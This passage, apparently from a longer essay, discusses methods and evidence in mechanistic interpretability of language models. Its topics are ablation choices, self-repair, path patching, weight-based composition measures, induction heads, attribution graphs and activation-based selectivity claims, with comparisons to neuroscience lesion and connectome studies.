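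Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows what such controls can and cannot establish. Each prompt gave GPT-2 small four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn, picked the five with the largest effects on half of the prompts, and measured those five again on the other half. On average, zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

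Huang then checked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for simple addition. They did in the first run, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). So copying depends on these heads, but they may do something that the model needs for almost any text. Even the location claim is incomplete by Mechanistic Validity's standard, because Huang used only zero ablation.

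The choice of metric also affects the result. GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, so its accuracy could not fall, whatever Huang removed. On the copying task it was 99.5% accurate, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Log-probabilities show changes in both cases.

### What to put in the component's place

A head's output on an input x is the sum of its average output μ and a part δ(x) that varies with the input:

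a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces the whole output with a(x′), the head's output on some other input x′, so later components receive a realistic vector with information from the wrong input.

A head's average output matters because later layers may learn to rely on it during training. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, zeroing the head can disturb those layers even if the head carries no information about the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give this as a likely reason why zero ablation produced noisy results in their study of indirect object identification. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names. All their test sentences repeat a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information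 that some name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

Mean ablation can also be too weak. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Resample ablation is noisy because each replacement brings in irrelevant content. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts.

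All three methods can have a side effect because the model rescales its final vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so after rescaling everything left in it counts for more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how often the vector shrank when they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where that head contributed most. It shrank on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer could raise the right token's logit, although the head had been pushing that logit up.

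Zero ablation of many heads at once is especially hard to interpret. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters kept 70% of its accuracy when the experimenters zeroed every head except a comparison group of "near-zero" heads. Zeroing only the comparison group reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that the first result may reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that had been interfering.

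Even a simple ablation is easy to get wrong in code. Huang found a program that was meant to zero a single attention head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, after the layer had mixed all its heads together. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five.

I expect mean or resample ablation to suit most claims about a particular task, since these claims are usually about whether the head carries information the task requires.

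### The indirect object heads before they had names

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases. The accuracy of about 80% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is lower, presumably because there the right name had to be more likely than every other token, not just the wrong name.

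Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that affect the output directly by using path patching, which is activation patching restricted to one route through the model. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output at the last position with its contribution for a sentence with three random names. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply raised it.

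At this point the researchers knew which heads mattered and in which direction, but not what any of them did. They chose the name "name mover" only after looking at where the heads attended, and then tested what the heads wrote.

The definition above would exclude heads 10.7 and 11.10 because it sets a threshold on Δ, and removing their direct contribution improves the score. But these heads still affect the behaviour, so a researcher who wants to understand it, and not just find what supports it, should apply the threshold to the absolute value of Δ.

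### Two heads with the same score

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1. The head may have added 2 to Mary's logit or subtracted 2 from John's. In the invented numbers below, all other tokens together are as likely as "Mary" in the intact model, and the ablation does not change their logits.

| Model | Mary's logit | John's logit | Difference | Probability of "Mary" |
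|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15 | 12 | 3 | 49% |
| Without a head that added 2 to "Mary" | 13 | 12 | 1 | 11% |
| Without a head that subtracted 2 from "John" | 15 | 14 | 1 | 42% |

Both heads have Δ = 2, and testing more sentences would not distinguish them on this metric, but the individual logits do. In the first case, "Mary" becomes much less likely, and most of the lost probability goes to tokens other than the two names. In the second, "Mary" loses only a little probability, all of it to "John".

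Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit from each one before comparing them. Even then, the individual logits do not show whether the head affected the output directly or through a later head.

### Important heads with small effects

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect. Ablation measures its total effect, which also includes whatever later components do differently once it is gone. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect because later components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. This may be surprising, since removing a component should also harm the parts that use its output.

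In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the model compensate for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

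When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), heads 10.7 and 11.10 also contribute, accounting for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers.

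Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work without them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. Rushing and Nanda found that models from several families self-repair on ordinary text when a single head is removed. They attribute perhaps 30% of this to the rescaling of the final vector, which requires no backup component. The amount of self-repair varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes the later parts overcorrect, so that the model does better without the head.

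Some compensation may come from how layers interact in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer stopped cancelling it and in some cases wrote in the same direction, which partly made up for the loss. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this cancellation, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation.

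A small Δ is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. Ablating groups of components helps, but there are too many groups to test them all. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the scores of the two. The scores were similar when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found groups whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two scores, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

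### Large effects from parts that are not needed

The opposite mistake is well documented in neuroscience. Zebra finches learn a courtship song, and a brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which Nif was injected with a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded to something like the babbling of young birds. The natural conclusion would be that Nif helps to produce the song.

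But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, the song was close to normal as soon as the birds sang again two days later. They had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned it. In recordings from HVC, activity dropped sharply when HVC lost its input from Nif, then recovered over the following hours. So HVC could produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input.

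Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed still had it when tested days later. Other researchers now compare their own results with the finch result. *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax* notes that the changes it reports lasted longer than the two days finches need to recover from the loss of Nif.

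Permanent lesions can also mislead. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one alone causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. The name movers and their backups behave similarly.

Ablating a head in a language model is more like the injection than the healed lesion, because the weights stay fixed and later layers can't adjust to the missing input. A head can therefore have a large Δ merely because later layers are tuned to its usual output. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average. Training the model a little after removing the head could stand in for the finches' recovery, but the model might then learn a new way to do the task. Otchy and colleagues could rule out such relearning only because their animals had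 no practice.

### Finding a fact and changing it

One would expect a correct claim about where a model stores a fact to show where to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle's city. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then copy activations from a few layers of the run without noise into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability presumably carry the fact.

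Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with a method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Tracing did not predict where this would work. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

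ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. This doesn't fully account for the result, which also held for other editing methods and for related tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, but that an edit to another layer can override them. On this view, tracing can correctly identify where a fact is stored without predicting where an edit will work. Tracing had also been useful in a coarser way, by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best.

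More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in layers with weak tracing effects. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that knowing a fact's location adds little to predictions of how the model will respond to an intervention, and that a weak trial intervention predicts the response much better. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may therefore do better to try a small change than to locate the behaviour first.

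### Location as a first result

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Martina Vilas and colleagues warn that researchers often treat location as a full explanation, which creates a false sense of understanding. They offer the editing results as a possible example, since researchers may have misidentified what the traced layers do because nobody had described step by step how the model produces the fact. This is plausible but untested, and Hase and colleagues' own explanation does not require such a mistake.

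The example from brain research is more convincing. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but they understood what each structure contributed only after working out what steps the processing might involve.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed random sets of attention heads in Llama and Qwen models and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered. This took up to 50 times fewer tests than removing heads one by one. Zeroing five heads could cut performance on a capability such as mathematics by up to 60% while largely sparing unrelated tasks. This is a strong claim about where a capability is located, but the method treats the heads' effects as additive, so it may underrate heads whose loss other heads compensate for.

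Bair and colleagues describe the heads as "functionally distinct components", but their experiments cannot show this. A "math head" might do arithmetic, or it might only help the model read digits. They also report that the model performed poorly when they kept these heads and removed most of the others, so much of the computation must happen outside these heads.

A location claim can be useful without any account of function. Someone who wants to disable a capability, for example, may only need to know which heads to remove. Mechanistic Validity says there is "nothing lesser" about such claims and notes that many of the field's best-known components were located before anyone described what they did.

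Locating a behaviour is also a sensible first step. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers ranked its 16 attention heads by zero ablation, and the same heads were the top six in all five training runs. They then tested how the heads were connected and compared the resulting circuit with random ones. In GPT-2 small, the first round of patching narrowed 144 heads to five, and Wang and colleagues could then examine what those five attend to and what they write.

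## Claims about what a component connects to

A location claim about the indirect object task could list the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the duplicate-token heads in any order without changing its meaning. A wiring claim adds arrows between them, each running from one component to a later one. An arrow means that changing the earlier component's output changes what the later one computes.

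### Why layer order is not enough

Each layer can read the output of every earlier layer, so many connections are possible. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In each pair, the later head can receive a signal from the earlier one through its query, key or value, which makes 28,512 possible connections between heads alone.

Many of these possible connections probably carry very little information. An attention head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to subspaces of only 64 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact.

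Two heads being active on the same inputs also doesn't show that they are connected. Both may be active whenever a name repeats because each detects the repetition independently. Even if the later head attends to the position where the earlier one wrote, the residual stream there is a sum of many contributions, and the later head may be reading a different one.

Mechanistic Validity therefore requires an experiment on the path itself that produces a much larger effect than experiments on comparable paths. It also requires the effect to run in only one direction, but paths in a transformer meet this requirement automatically because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single run.

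### Path patching

Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 influences where the name mover 9.9 looks. We need an original sentence, in which John's name repeats, and a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. The method that Wang and colleagues introduced then works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take 8.6's output from the second sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Save the query that 9.9 computes.
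3. Run the original sentence once more with the saved query in 9.9. Let everything after 9.9 run as usual, and measure the logit difference between the two names.

Because the other heads are fixed in step 2, only the direct route from 8.6 can have changed the query. A direct route here can pass through layers of neurons, but not through other heads. Ordinary activation patching would change the input to every component that receives 8.6's output, so it could not isolate this route's effect.

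Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head to the queries of all three name movers. Four heads mattered, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which they call S-inhibition heads. Patching these four together made the name movers attend more to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure one step further back and found four heads that affect the S-inhibition heads, mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values. Two of these are duplicate-token heads, so the connection from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads was patched directly, which settles the conflict between Mechanistic Validity's pages about it.

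Further patching showed that the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that implied a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8% of that same baseline.

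The second input determines what a patch can detect. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Giving the head a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that there is a number without conveying which one, in which case only the noise would remove that information.

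Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also extended the method to any set of paths. Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. The model computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the model. To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, we replace only the first x, the one inside both functions, with another input. If the claim is right, the model's output will not change.

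Passing such a test shows that the chosen paths suffice on the inputs tested, but the model may also use other paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among parts that always agree. Any majority of the parts is enough to predict the result, so a diagram that leaves out the rest would pass the test.

Testing thousands of connections one by one is slow. *Attribution patching*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches from two forward runs and one backward run. A variant called edge attribution patching uses such estimates to rank the connections for a task. Because the effects are only estimated, it makes sense to then test the top-ranked connections by actually patching them.

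### Reading connections from the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no inputs at all. Let W_QK be the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, so that the head's attention score from position i to position j is x_i · W_QK x_j, up to a constant. With a prime marking the later of two heads, the composition score for a connection through the later head's keys is

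‖W′_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a connection through queries, one transposes W′_QK, and for a connection through values, one replaces it with W′_OV.

The score measures how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with the directions the later head reads from. If the earlier head wrote to only one direction and the later head read from only one, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Real heads use many directions, and even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected by chance.

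The measure is easy to get wrong. A bug in Elhage and colleagues' code made their original diagram show too few connections. In the corrected diagram, two of the later heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score. Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, does not depend on the size of the weights. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that one head writes to with the subspace that another head reads from, by adding up the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between them. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3.

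Yamagiwa and colleagues used each measure to rank all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, then checked how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles, mostly from Wang and colleagues' circuit. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The Projection Kernel did better for connections through queries (0.446 against 0.227), keys (0.451 against 0.352) and values (0.289 against 0.215), though two general similarity measures scored higher than both on values. The Projection Kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models.

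A quarter of the heads are labelled, so a random ranking would presumably score about 0.25, and the composition score barely beat that. A measure can score well on this test by finding heads that belong to the circuit, even if the two heads in a pair are not connected. Some of the Projection Kernel's top pairs match known connections, such as the one from 8.10 to 9.6, but other connections that Wang and colleagues found are missing even from its top 30.

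Weights show which signals a head could receive on any text, and path patching shows which ones make a difference on particular texts. A claim about what a head connects to is most convincing when both kinds of evidence support it.

### Induction heads

The best-known connection between attention heads lets a model repeat a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it predicts "athan" with high probability, though many other names begin with N.

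Elhage and colleagues explain this with two heads. At each position, a *previous-token head* attends one token back and adds a vector that identifies that token. The vector added at "athan" therefore indicates that the previous token was "N". When "N" appears again, an *induction head* in a later layer forms a query from it that matches this vector, so the head attends to "athan" and raises that token's logit.

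The algebra shows where the signal enters. Let t_j be the vector for the token at position j and p_j the vector for the token before it. Ignoring rescaling, position information and all other heads, the stream at j is t_j + W_OV p_j after the previous-token head has written to it. The induction head's attention score from i to j is then

t_i · W′_QK t_j + t_i · W′_QK W_OV p_j

The first term compares the current token with the token at j. The second compares the current token with the token before j and is large when they are the same. The composition score measures the size of W′_QK W_OV, the matrix in the second term.

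We can describe the induction head in isolation as attending to positions whose keys match its query and copying the tokens there, but which token it copies depends on what the keys contain. If the earlier head marked each position with the token *two* places back, in the same format, an induction head with the same weights would raise "and" instead of "athan". The claim that it copies whatever followed the current token last time is therefore partly a claim about another head. Some functional claims include a wiring claim in this way, but the claim that a head copies any name it attends to does not.

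Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the two-head account by path patching in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no neurons. They fed the real text through certain paths into the two induction heads and unrelated text through the others. On their scale, 100% means that the model predicts every token as well as it did before patching, and 0% means that it does no better than if all paths through the induction heads carried unrelated text.

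| Paths carrying the real text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the two-head account | 28.2% |
| Also paths through first-layer heads that read the current token | 48.6% |
| Also paths that let the heads match up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head repeat likely words without a match | 73.5% |

The two-head account is correct but leaves out most of what these heads do on ordinary text. Examining where the diagram failed led to the last addition, which is that one of the heads also favours words that have already appeared and are of a kind that tends to recur, whatever came before them.

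An induction head's contribution also depends on which components read its output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the other two heads that feed the S-inhibition heads are induction heads. On repeated random tokens they attend and copy as expected, but in the indirect object task the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues describe this as a different function from the original. In Craver's terms, the contextual description has changed, though the isolated description may not have.

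### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Researchers have to search for connections in an artificial network even though its weights are all in a file and, together with the input, determine every output. This complete wiring diagram does not necessarily explain what each component does.

The diagram of which components *can* affect which explains very little, because it is the same for every model with this architecture, even before training. All the information specific to the trained GPT-2 small is in its more than 100 million weights.

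In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "straightforward explanation" for the trace of a network's computation, a record of every step. If a network f gives the output y for an input x, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, and one is available for every network and every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think the trace is usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

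The trace is also accurate, but it lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, and the steps of a trace match them perfectly. They hold that we understand something when we can use its regularities to describe it more briefly and to predict new cases, but that brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A trace covers only one input, and getting the next output from the weights requires running the network again.

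Strictly speaking, the weights do supply a functional claim about every head, since the formula Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, with all the numbers filled in, describes exactly how the head turns its input into its output. This seems to me to show that exactness is not what people want from such claims. Elhage and colleagues reached a similar point with models with a single layer of attention, which they could rewrite as enormous tables of how each earlier token changes the score of each possible next token. They concluded that they understood such a model as one might understand a giant linear regression, with no algorithmic mystery left but far too much detail to keep in mind. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had earlier met a related difficulty when they applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor whose connections were all known.

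The account of induction heads has the opposite strengths. It can be stated in a few sentences, and it correctly predicts that the heads will find earlier matches in repeated sequences of random tokens, which would never have appeared in training. But in a test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the simple version explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that whether an explanation is good enough depends on its purpose, and that applies here. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour will want more detail than someone curious about how it copies.

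### Attribution graphs

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 as an attempt to make the trace readable. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons using learned features, few of which are active at once. Then, for a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the model's output. They discard weak connections and group features that seem to mean similar things.

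In one well-known example, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph's arrows run from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that make "Austin" a more likely output. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Testing the model itself matters because the arrows describe the second network, which only approximates it.

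These graphs are wiring diagrams, and much of what they seem to explain comes from their labels. Researchers usually choose a label such as "Texas" by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, so the label depends on a claim about when the feature is active. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Researchers also disagree about whether learned features are the right units at all.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the connections that determine where a head attends. For the sentence about Nathan, the original type of graph would show that "athan" contributed to the prediction but not why a head attended to "athan", which is the interesting part of induction. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

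### What a fly's wiring predicts

Neuroscientists can map every synapse in a piece of brain with an electron microscope, but the map does not show how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) tests how much one can predict without these measurements.

Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network in which each of 45,669 units stands for a neuron in the fly's visual system. The units belong to 64 cell types and have about 1.5 million connections, taken from the connectome. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers for the strengths of synapses and the properties of cells. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. They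 trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that did best.

Some fly neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The trained networks' typical prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it was known from experiments. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Networks with the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted well whether cells preferred brighter or dimmer light, but they predicted the cells' preferred direction of motion poorly. Networks trained on the task with only coarse information about which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

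The successful predictions mostly concern when a cell responds, so they are activation claims. They are valuable evidence about function, but they do not show how a T4 cell combines its inputs to detect motion. Someone could look for the answer in the trained network, where every number is known, but would face the same problem as with GPT-2.

Wiring can also suggest a function directly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) uses connectivity to predict that six cell types in the fly help it see shapes by registering the orientation of what is in front of it. Experiments would need to test this prediction.

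### Explaining by the pattern of connections

Kostić and Khalifa, in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, argue that some topological explanations do not describe mechanisms. Their first example is the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which is a "small-world" network. Neurons that share a neighbour tend to be connected, yet any two neurons are only a few steps apart. If the connections had been regular or random, information would have spread less efficiently. The shape of the network therefore explains a capacity of the whole system.

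A mechanist can accept that example, since its nodes are real neurons and its connections are real synapses. Kostić and Khalifa therefore rely on a harder case, a study of the macaque cortex by Adachi and colleagues. Some areas of the cortex have correlated activity although no direct anatomical connection joins them. Adachi and colleagues compared the brain's network with thousands of randomly generated ones and concluded that the amount of this correlated activity is explained by how often certain patterns of connection among three areas occur across the whole network. Kostić and Khalifa grant that the areas and their anatomical connections could be parts of a mechanism. But they deny that the explanation works by showing how those parts produce the phenomenon, and they also deny that the phenomenon is at a higher level than the parts.

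A topological explanation still depends on how signals travel. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, earlier studies found that the fly's connectome is a small-world network, which could imply effective communication across the whole brain. But the paper's own model of neural activity suggests small, independent circuits that have little effect on neurons outside them. The wiring diagram is compatible with both accounts, so deciding between them requires stimulating neurons and measuring the effects.

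Even if Kostić and Khalifa are right, their examples explain features of a whole network. Similarly, a language model might still work after losing a head because many other routes lead to the output, and we could explain this without knowing what information those routes carry. We would need to know that to explain why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

The pattern of connections can, however, explain why a particular part matters so much. Craver doubts that networks of correlated brain activity explain brain function, but Kostić and Khalifa note in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?* that he still says damage to highly connected hubs causes unusually wide-ranging deficits. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a possible hub in GPT-2 small, head 4.7, whose weights overlap strongly with those of many earlier and later heads. The overlaps suggested that the head might simply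 relay information from the current position, but they had to look at its attention pattern to confirm that each token attends mostly to itself.

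## Claims about when a component is active

Activation claims are based on records such as the attention pattern of head 4.7. A researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, measures how strongly a component responds to each, and describes the pattern. Because researchers don't have to intervene in the model, they can easily produce these claims for millions of components.

### Three neurons with the same record

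The variable a is 1 if a text mentions a bank and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the text mentions money and 0 otherwise. The columns below show three neurons that respond to these properties. ReLU is the nonlinearity that turns negative sums into zero.

| Input (a, b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a) | ReLU((a + b)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
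| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a collection of financial news where every article about a bank also mentions money, and vice versa, only the top two rows occur. The three neurons then have identical activations, so any statistic calculated from those activations is also identical, and adding a million similar articles would not distinguish the neurons. One article about a river bank that doesn't mention money would distinguish all three, because one neuron needs both properties, one detects banks and one takes an average.

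Activation records therefore determine a component's function only on the sampled inputs. If the properties came in degrees, even all four rows would not be enough to determine it. A neuron that computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) matches the first column, but at a = b = 0.9 it gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. A real neuron's input is a vector of hundreds of continuous numbers, so no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the possible inputs.

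The records also leave out what a neuron writes, just as an attention pattern does for a head.

### Firing rates and selectivity

The simplest statistic is a firing rate, the share of positions in a dataset where a component's activation is above a threshold. A histogram of the activations gives more detail. Either supports a statement such as "this neuron is active on 2% of the words in these articles", which doesn't identify those words. Researchers call a learned feature "dead" if its firing rate on their dataset is zero.

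A selectivity score also needs labels that sort the inputs into classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The score measures how sharply the neuron's average activation on these pictures separates the class it responds to most from the rest. A neuron that carries a little information about every class also scores low, so a low score does not mean that the neuron carries no information.

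The word "selective" covers a wide range of behaviour. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) point out in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* that the usual criterion for a face-selective unit is only that it responds more to faces than to anything else. A unit that responds only to faces meets this criterion, and so does one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces.

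Dipani and Ratan Murty applied a standard test from brain imaging to 36 trained vision networks and found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs with brain recordings from eight people. After correction for noise, the responses of different people's face areas had a median correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the best network's face-selective units and these brain areas was 0.32 lower. The label "face-selective" was true of both the brain areas and the units, although they responded quite differently to individual photographs.

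### Whether selective neurons matter

Researchers had often focused on highly selective neurons, assuming they were important. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers by zeroing one unit at a time and comparing the damage with the unit's selectivity. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

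The test has limits that Morcos and colleagues partly acknowledge. They measured selectivity for whole classes, such as cats, not simpler features, such as curves. They also removed one unit at a time, which can hide the importance of units that duplicate each other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues got the same result with single units, but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when they removed many units at once.

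In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to penalise selectivity, instead of using ablation. The networks did not need selective units to work, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. However, a network that has selective units may still be using them.

More recent work on language models often picks neurons by their effect rather than their activity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to estimate each neuron's effect on a task, then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% with their values on another input. Doing this to neurons chosen for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks such as arithmetic or social reasoning by less than 0.5%. So these models contain specialised neurons, though a search for high activity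 might not have found them.

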